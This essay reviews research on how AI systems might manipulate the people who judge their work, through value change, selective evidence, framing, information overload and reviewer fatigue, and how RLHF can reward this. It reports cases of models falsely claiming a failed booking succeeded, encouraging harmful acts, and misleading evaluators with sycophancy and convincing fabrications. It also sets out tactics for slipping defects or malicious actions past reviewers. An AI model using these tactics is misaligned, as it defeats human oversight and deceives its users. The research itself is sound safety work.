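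The second is deliberate manipulation, where Dai thought the attacker would have the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has the much harder task of telling manipulation apart from useful information. People could cut themselves off from all outside influence, but then they would also stop learning. Dai added that this would mainly hurt people who are unsure of their values. Someone certain of a simple creed can tell their AI to block every message that might change it.

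One of Dai's readers objected that Dai had the danger backwards, because a grand theory may tell someone to kill a whole class of people, and their gut feeling is what stops them. Dai came to think of intuition and reasoning as imperfect checks on each other, since both can be wrong in the same direction. Another reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken when they are the standard for what counts as a mistake. Dai had no precise answer, but thought that values only make sense across a limited range of situations, and that essentially random reactions outside that range shouldn't count as what someone really wants.

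That last objection is the hardest, and it applies to judges too, because calling a judge "corrupted" assumes some standard other than the judge's current values.

Paul Christiano, who introduced iterated amplification, avoids this by defining corruption in terms of behaviour. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself cooperating on a problem. An *attack* is a sequence of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project.

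Christiano distinguishes attacks from random lapses. If each of ten copies independently goes wrong on one day in a million, the chance that two or more go wrong on the same day is about 4.5 in 100 billion, so the others can nearly always outvote the bad one. But an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt all ten. The same is true of a panel of human judges, to the extent that they share weaknesses. Christiano proposes splitting questions up so that no copy sees an input complex enough to contain an attack.

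Christiano's definition is clearer than Dai's, but it misses an important case. It doesn't count the judge whose weight on safety has fallen to 0.4 as attacked, because that judge is still honest, follows instructions and wants the project to succeed.

Christiano agreed with Dai that there are inputs on which people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. They disagreed about how much this matters. Dai thought the existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived fairly soon. Christiano thought work on AI's motives was about ten times more valuable than work on changes in values, and was happy with roughly ten times as many people working on it.

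One reason was that Christiano thought careful people could already protect themselves fairly well. In an extreme case, someone could live and reflect in isolation, at their own pace, while AI systems looked after their resources until they were ready to take control. Christiano thought a bigger obstacle was that most people don't care much how their values change. Dai found this hard to reconcile with a low estimate of the loss.

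They also described the problem differently. Christiano preferred to say that society's values will change and that people have preferences about how. Dai replied that this assumes there are no correct values to discover. Dai noted that mathematicians don't merely have preferences about how their beliefs will change, because they want their beliefs to be true. If some values are correct, losing them could be much worse than Christiano's description suggests.

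Christiano was also unsure what would make an argument "unreasonably" persuasive. Suppose an argument convinces someone, who then reads a step-by-step account of how it did so and still thinks they were right to be convinced. Suppose they also stand by that second judgement after examining it in the same way. Christiano found it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument that would survive this. This version of the reflection test seems stronger for arguments about facts than for arguments about values, since the reluctant parent could examine every step that led to their new love and approve of them all.

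There is still little evidence about how easily AI can change people's values. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) distinguishes persuasion aimed at beliefs from persuasion aimed at preferences, emotions, identity or attention, and warns that AI could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection. But Linch notes that laboratory studies mostly measure changes in attitude within a single text conversation. These may not be changes in values, since someone can change their mind about a policy after learning about its effects without wanting anything different.

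### Rewards that an AI system can change

Carroll and colleagues offer the most systematic treatment of the problem. The usual mathematical model of a system that learns from rewards is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with R_θ, which depends on the person's cognitive state θ. The probabilities then cover how the system's action a at time t changes θ as well as the outside world s:

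$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

They call the result a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. In this model, a system influences a person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Teaching and manipulation both count as influence. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach.

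In a toy case, a judge scores a system's work over ten rounds. Policy A leaves the judge's values, θ, unchanged, and its work scores 5 in each round. Policy B changes θ during the first round, and its work is worth 2 a round by the old values and 9 by the new ones. Policy A is equivalent to doing nothing, and its work would also score 5 by the new values.

The old values favour A and the new ones favour B, so the case is normatively ambiguous. A developer has to choose whose values count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which give these results:

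| Objective | How it scores the work | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By the values the judge starts with | 50 | 20 | A |
| Final reward | By the values the judge ends with | 50 | 90 | B |
| Real-time reward | By the judge's values at the start of each round | 50 | 83 | B |
| Myopic reward | By current values, looking only one round ahead | 5 | 2 | A |
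| Natural shifts | By the values the judge would have had anyway | 50 | 20 | A |
| Constrained real-time | By current values, but with no influence on θ allowed | 50 | Not allowed | A |
| Privileged reward | By whichever values the developer considers correct | 50 | 20 or 90 | Depends |
| ParetoUD | By all reachable values, none of which may prefer inaction | 50 by both | 20 and 90 | A |

Final reward ignores the original judge completely. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles it, because people compare outputs after reading them.

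Under real-time reward, later scores can make up for the first round's low score, even though counting each round as the judge experiences it sounds fairer. B overtakes A by the second round, with 11 points to 10. If changing the judge took 20 rounds, B would need more than 35 rounds to come out ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of values and cannot go back after changing. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

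Planning only one round ahead avoids the problem in this example, but not in general. Clickbait brings a recommender system immediate reward but reduces its users' trust later, so a system with a short planning horizon will choose it and one with a longer horizon may not.

Five of the eight objectives select policy A, but whether that is a reason to use one of them depends on how policy B changes the judge's values. Suppose that in B the system truthfully tells the judge how the plans under review affect a group of people the judge had never thought about, and the judge comes to care about them. The numbers can stay the same. The resulting work is worth 2 by the old values, which gave those people no weight, and 9 by the new ones. The same five objectives would still select A, which would keep the judge from learning about these people. Carroll and colleagues found that retelling one of their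 own examples could likewise make the same influence seem desirable, and they conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to determine the right answer.

Optimizing for a judge's initial preferences is the most natural way to protect the judge, but it has other problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. If he later loses interest in conspiracy theories, the best policy according to his initial preferences is to draw him back in. Updating the reward model regularly may not help, because a system that keeps Bob's preferences from changing will learn the same preferences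 at each update.

An AI judged by a person's initial values can still have reasons to change that person. The would-be poet's assistant follows his initial values perfectly, and this turns him into someone who hates his life.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, comes close to requiring the person's approval both before and after their values change. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved by one set of values without doing worse by another. Persuading the judge in thirty small steps would not get round this test, because the whole sequence is still judged by the original values. But a policy fails if it is worse than doing nothing by any reachable set of values, even a fanatic's, so in the conspiracy example the only acceptable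 policy is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Developers must accept one of these drawbacks or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. The examples are deliberately simple and involve no human data, but they are enough to show that each objective can fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly how people's values work and change. Real systems would have to learn this, which makes the problem harder.

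A more important limitation is that their reward functions can't directly score the change from one θ to another. A judge might be happy to care less about safety after hearing good arguments but object to the same change if flattery caused it. The model can't directly represent that preference, so it can't fully account for the idea that a fair process makes a change legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose values should count. For oversight, much depends on how long the judge's values have to stay fixed. Someone reviewing a single plan can write down the weight on safety beforehand and stick to it, whatever the system argues. If the arguments seem good, the organisation can reconsider the weight before the next review, without the system's help. Fixing the weight for one review therefore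 has little downside, but training one model after another for years on the same fixed judgements would have a much larger one, because it would preserve any moral mistakes in them.

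## Steering what the judge attends to

Before a review, a judge can write down how much weight to give safety, which protects that weight from persuasion. But the judge still needs evidence about how safe the plan is, and much of it comes from the AI system that wrote the plan. The system can choose which tests to run, present the results in an order that favors the plan, influence which question they seem to answer, or hand over more evidence than anyone could check. It can do all this without making a false statement or changing what the judge wants.

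### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much a persuader can gain just by choosing which evidence to produce. In its example, a prosecutor and a trial judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he decided, and the law requires him to report the full result.

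If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He can do better with a less precise investigation. Suppose it returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a share x of the innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a defendant with a "guilty" result is guilty is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{"guilty"}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}$$

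This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so x can be as high as 3/7. At that value, the share of defendants the judge convicts is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the prosecutor pools innocent defendants with guilty ones, but keeps enough guilty ones in the pool that the judge still wants to convict.

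No other investigation can produce a higher conviction rate. The judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal the 0.3 she started with, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Her belief is at least 0.5 in the share c of cases where she convicts, and at least zero in the rest, so the average is at least 0.5c. This means 0.5c is at most 0.3, and c is at most 0.6.

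The judge reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right in all of the 40% of cases where she acquits and in half of the 60% where she convicts, which adds up to 70%. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

Someone approving AI outputs could be in the same position. Suppose 30% of a system's plans are safe, and the judge approves any plan that is at least as likely to be safe as not. If all the safe plans and 3/7 of the unsafe ones pass a test, the judge will approve the 60% of plans that pass, and half of those are unsafe. The test has only two possible results, so limiting how much information the AI can send the judge would not by itself prevent this.

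The size of the gain depends on how the judge turns beliefs into a verdict. A judge who required a 90% probability of safety would approve at most 0.3/0.9 of the plans, or one in three. If the judge recorded a probability instead of a yes or no, the recorded probabilities would average 30% whichever test the system chose, so the system would gain nothing on average. The problem would return if someone then approved every plan whose recorded probability was above a threshold.

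### Which assumptions hold for an AI

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't change what the judge wants. Their other assumptions fit an AI and its judge less well.

The trial judge knows how the investigation works and can allow for its false positives. A person reviewing a plan usually sees the test results but not how the system chose the tests, which makes the reviewer much easier to persuade. If the trial judge wrongly believed that the investigation always found the truth, the prosecutor could use one that found everyone guilty, and the judge would convict them all.

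The prosecutor also cannot hide or distort a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. An AI system may have no such constraint. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed set of evidence for each case. The reward depended almost entirely on how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. When the juror began at a 10% probability of conviction, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Some of this may have been confusion, since the models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications. Because the juror was an AI, the experiment doesn't show that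 people would have believed the fabricated claims, but a developer can't assume that a system trained to persuade will stick to the evidence.

Developers can make the assumption more realistic. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, which Kamenica and Gentzkow give as an example of real commitment. A developer could similarly settle on the tests before the system writes its plan, and run them on a machine the system does not control. The system could not then misreport the results, but if it had helped choose the tests, it could still have picked ones that suit it.

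Being free to lie would not help the prosecutor against a fully rational judge. She would know that he would report "guilty" whatever he found, so she would ignore him and acquit everyone. This is why the prosecutor "obviously values commitment", as *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) puts it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than their model does, but this limit applies only if the judge reasons perfectly.

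Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked readers of LessWrong whether the Bayesian persuasion model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Charlie Steiner replied that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update by Bayes' rule. Eric Neyman thought the greater challenge was getting the AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes it does. He also thought that in most cases nobody could list all the relevant possibilities in advance. Both objections seem right, and they limit what the model can predict about real judges. The model still shows that an honest system and a perfectly rational judge are not enough for good verdicts if the system chooses what to investigate.

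People often fail to correct for evidence they haven't seen, even when they know how the evidence they were shown was selected. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

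Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. Those four numbers average 130. The two missing numbers must be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate is 110. For about 60% of Enke's participants, the most typical answer either fully corrected for the missing numbers or ignored them. More people ignored them when the arithmetic was harder, while a simple reminder reduced the neglect by about half. Judges of AI outputs might benefit from a similar reminder to ask which tests they have not seen, but their task would be harder than the participants' because they rarely know how the tests they see were selected.

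### Order, framing and volume

The order of the evidence doesn't affect the conclusion of a perfectly rational judge who reads everything, but it can when the judge is able to stop early. Suppose a judge starts out thinking a plan is as likely to be safe as not. Each passed test doubles the odds that it is safe, each failed test halves them, and the judge stops once the odds reach eight to one either way. The plan has passed five tests and failed five, so the full record leaves the odds where they started. If the judge sees three passes first, the judge stops and approves the plan, about 89% sure that it is safe. Seeing three failures first would lead the judge to reject the same plan with equal confidence.

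The system can also present its conclusion before the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring that found people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A judge could guard against this by writing down a provisional verdict before reading the system's conclusion.

Framing changes which question the judge tries to answer. A coding agent may truthfully report that all tests pass when the judge needs to know whether the program does what the customer asked. The question about tests is easier, so the judge may answer it instead without noticing. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and found that developers treated passing tests as a guarantee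 of correct code. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a similar substitution in institutions, where an AI system may turn need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, before anyone makes a decision.

Framing can gradually become value change. A developer whose attention has been steered still cares about the customer's request but forgets to check it, whereas one whose standard has changed has come to think that passing the tests is all that matters.

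Handing over too much material can work even when the system has to disclose everything. Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, models a firm that must tell consumers about a product's bad features. The firm's best response is to reveal them among a mass of irrelevant facts. Suppose an AI system discloses 20 facts about a plan, two of which would lead the judge to reject it, and the judge has time to examine ten at random. The chance of missing both is

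$$\frac{10 \times 9}{20 \times 19} \approx 24\%$$

If the system adds 180 true but harmless facts, the chance of missing both rises to

$$\frac{190 \times 189}{200 \times 199} \approx 90\%$$

This is separate from any effect the number of claims has on a message's persuasiveness, because here the judge may pay no attention to the extra facts.

Requiring a short, clear disclosure may not solve the problem. Persson shows that a firm may respond by making the product itself more complicated, so that even a clear description contains more than the consumer can take in. A coding agent could similarly spread a simple change over forty files. Persson's results are theoretical and concern consumers, but they suggest that a limit on the length of explanations should come with a limit on the complexity of the work.

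### Where overseers look when nobody is steering them

People often check the wrong things even when no one is manipulating them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent on six short tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants had to get a passing result before moving on, but the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

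All the correct programs passed the checks, and so did half of the defective ones. Since only a third of the programs were correct, a program that passed was as likely to be defective as correct. Participants did not know these proportions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

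Few of these failures came from doing nothing beyond the required check, which happened in only six of the 71 cases. In 23, participants did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they investigated a plausible problem that wasn't the real one. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, though in five of these they didn't realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

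One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would have been sensible but would not have revealed the defect. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. An agent could therefore hide a defect by suggesting tests that the program would pass, without discouraging checking. Some participants made this easy by asking the agent to write the tests.

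Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of that gap may be the time it took to fix the code. After feedback on their first three solutions, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. A visible failure may have briefly made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. That last group included only six people, so the drop is suggestive at best.

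The tasks were short and artificial, and success varied from 8% on one to 75% on another, so the overall rate is weak evidence about professional work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort. Some apparent inattention may have been a reasonable decision not to care much about a laboratory exercise, and the researchers did not measure participants' values.

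Fatigue adds to the problem when a judge must give many verdicts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires, to see how many of an agent's actions a person should have to approve. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by how dangerous they were, deliberately including many hard cases. A language model gave most of the unclear actions a risk score, and those above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeded their capacity. Each further review lowered their reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

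| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending all actions to the reviewer let through more danger than sending about two thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and a cautious policy sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. Under a policy that sent only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

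These figures come from a simulation in which Turan assumed that reviewers tire, and the harm from asking them too often follows from that assumption. Turan acknowledges that the simulation is optimistic about reviewers, because real people make mistakes even when they are fresh. The professional testers in Anthropic's study got worse over a session, which supports Turan's general point. But they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue was probably not the main problem. Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product, but a test on real people is still much better evidence about fatigue than a simulation.

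Users also protect their own attention by reducing the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. An agent that asks too often may therefore face fewer checks, even if nobody designed it to wear people down.

### When selecting evidence becomes manipulation

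A natural objection is that leaving things out is not in itself manipulation, since every summary does it. All advisers select evidence, and they are useful because they do. A doctor who described every published trial to a patient would be no help. A judge with an hour to review a large code change also needs someone to decide what is worth reading, and the system that wrote the code may know best where the difficult parts are.

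Every summary leaves things out, and a good one leaves out only what would not have changed the judge's mind. Selection becomes manipulation when the system omits or buries something that would have changed the verdict, does so because of that effect, and the judge doesn't know to allow for it. As with other kinds of manipulation, training can produce this without intent. A system that leaves out a decisive test result because it misjudged the result's importance has made a mistake. That may be just as dangerous as manipulation, but it calls for better summaries rather than protection from a persuader.

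By this standard, the prosecutor in the original example is not manipulating the judge, because she knows how he chose the investigation and has already allowed for its false positives. If she did not know, the same investigation would be manipulative. Either way, half the people she convicts are innocent, so making the selection rule public is not enough for good oversight. The judge, or someone else with no stake in the verdict, also needs the power to order a better investigation.

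It is hard to tell from a single summary whether a system left something out to save space or to win approval, but the difference may become visible over many reviews. The developer could have a second reviewer examine all the material for a random sample of plans, then compare that reviewer's verdicts with those the judges reached from the summaries. If the system omits things only to save space, some omissions should make good plans look worse. If nearly all the disagreements are over plans that the judges approved and the second reviewer rejected, the summaries are probably biased towards approval. This only works if someone can understand all the material, which may not be the case for the most capable systems.

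## Does training on human verdicts reward manipulation?

A developer who wants honest work and never asks for persuasion could still train a system that manipulates its judges. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Training makes a system more likely to produce outputs that win approval.
2. Approval depends on the judge's state of mind as well as on the quality of the work.
3. Some outputs change the judge's state of mind.
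4. For some tasks, changing the judge is easier than doing better work.

If all four are true, training can favour manipulation that nobody intended. How often this happens depends on the task, the judges and the training method.

### Training strengthens whatever wins approval

In RLHF, developers usually reward a model for approval but penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. The best policy under this trade-off has a known form. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. Then the trained model's probability of giving y is

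$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's answers is misleading, and the reward model scores misleading answers one point above honest ones. That gap corresponds to a prediction that judges will prefer the misleading answer about 73% of the time. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by e⁵, or about 148, so about 13% of the trained model's answers are misleading. With β at 0.1, about 96% are. The calculation uses only the score, so the reason judges preferred an answer doesn't affect the result.

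Reward can strengthen misleading answers only if the starting model sometimes gives them, so that π₀ is above zero for those answers. Even a model already trained to behave well may give them often enough. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using ratings from users simulated by other language models as the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their test conversations. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave it good ratings if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. Random variation among the model's answers was enough to produce such responses, without a training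 method designed to search for them.

Training on real people's reactions has had milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji from users. Only about 0.1% of replies did. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none. Its tone was more positive and bubbly, and it scored worse on the helpfulness and safety rewards.

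Han and colleagues also found that too much weight on hearts led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used hearts to end a conversation warmly, so the model could get more of them by saying goodbye, which is easier than giving better answers. The extra hearts are good evidence that training follows approval but weak evidence of manipulation, because some users may have liked the warmer tone.

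### Approval depends on the judge

Collecting more verdicts averages out judges' random mistakes, but not their systematic ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many mistakes are systematic. People often have no settled opinion about what they are rating and form one on the spot from contextual cues. In two RLHF datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters also changes whose views count, so these figures don't measure how far an AI could push any one judge. But they do show that the inconsistencies skew ratings in particular directions, which training can exploit.

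Lambert notes that preference data can encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by giving too much weight to support and confidence compared with accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link preference data to later changes in a model's behaviour. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the mechanism: if answers that endorse the user's view already tend to earn higher rewards, the reward model learns to reward agreement in itself, and training amplifies it.

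According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because a choice between two answers can't express everything a person cares about. This seems too strong, since a reward model can learn to penalise empty agreement if judges often see agreeable answers that they know are wrong and reject them. Empty agreement is much harder to correct when the judge shares the user's mistake.

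### Outputs can change the judge

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested what happens when developers reward changes of mind directly. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a language model. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect.

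Training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. With reward modelling, the smallest model in this part of the study moved opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale, up from about six. Across the open models, reward modelling increased persuasion by 2.3 points on average and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The gain was about 0.6 points for models that leading companies had already trained extensively, possibly because their drafts differed less from one another.

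The false claims may have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The reward model seems to have scored replies higher when they contained more factual claims, and accuracy fell. Training a model to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by almost five points, with no significant gain in persuasion.

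Ordinary RLHF rewards approval, not changes of opinion, so this experiment shows what selection can do when someone uses it to change listeners' minds. A comparison between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o is closer to normal practice. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about their training to show whether human ratings caused the difference.

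Paid judges have some protection against manipulation that people chatting about politics do not. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, as Williams and colleagues point out. Side-by-side comparison also helps. If one answer persuades the judge to care less about safety, the judge will apply the lower standard to both answers, and the persuasive one gains only if it is the less safe of the two. Users who give a thumbs-up to a single answer have neither protection, because they aren't comparing two answers and have already revealed a lot about themselves.

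### When misleading is easier than working

In some tasks, no honest response will please the judge. In another setting from Williams and colleagues, a simulated user asked an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error. During training, the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea.

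The best-known evidence from real judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The study trained models of about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on two tasks: answering a question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The question-answering task used two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one to general chatbot preferences.

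| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | Wrong outputs judged correct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. Evaluators used all the available time on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Wen and colleagues had rewarded this model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human judgment.

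Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on this work and found serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they inspected the code and found that the training run had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model, which didn't see the passage at all, could not check its answers. In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

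When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They concluded that the missing text explained the original result. But when they used the newer model with the passage cut as in the original set-up, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, once, and didn't rerun the study with human evaluators.

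In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, Wen's team replied that training software commonly cuts inputs. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long text. The original paper did not mention this choice and presented the set-up as standard practice.

The critique doesn't dispute that the evaluators approved more wrong answers, but it undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such models. The repaired experiment turned out as one would expect from the fourth premise. Once the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, honest work was the easier way to earn reward. Developers can usually create these conditions for questions about a short story, but not always when the system knows far more than its judge. In that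 case, an answer that merely looks right may earn as much reward as one that is right.

### Finding weak points without looking for them

Suppose someone protects a computer network with an imperfect alarm. They try many settings and keep the ones that leave the alarm silent. Eventually they may keep one that lets attackers in without setting off the alarm, even though they only wanted a secure network. Wei Dai used a similar example in a discussion with Christiano and others about how to design rewards.

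Christiano had suggested that overseers could protect themselves if they were smarter than the system and could watch it think, because they might then notice it planning an attack. Dai replied that this wouldn't help if the training process, rather than the system's own planning, found the attack. The system might be thinking about something unrelated to deceiving its judge, in a way that happened to trigger a flaw in the judge's evaluation. It would have learned to think that way only because it earned high rewards.

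Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern but was more hopeful, because training changes a model gradually. Overseers could inspect successive versions, find where an attack began to develop and retrain from just before that point. They could also retrain any model they were unsure about. Dai answered that even a dumb search might eventually find every weakness with enough computing power, and that future training methods might make sudden jumps. Hubinger still expected training to be slow and continuous, but admitted that the hard part was knowing what an attack looks like.

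The experiments by Williams and colleagues give Dai's worry some support. The researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An overseer searching the reasoning for plans to win a good rating would have found few, but would still have learned that the model was often willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. But written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer.

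The same study found that when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them and to behave well with nearly everyone else. An average over all users would have hidden this behaviour. The model also scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered it.

Developers can combine approval with a second reward or a filter. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in standard safety data, which did little even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the assistant to manipulate users differently. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and more often talked users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to recognise.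 Williams and colleagues didn't try these methods with real users, and a stronger filter might have done better.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

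Users' verdicts also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. A bias towards agreeable answers could therefore favour the model both in training and in the test meant to catch problems introduced by training. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

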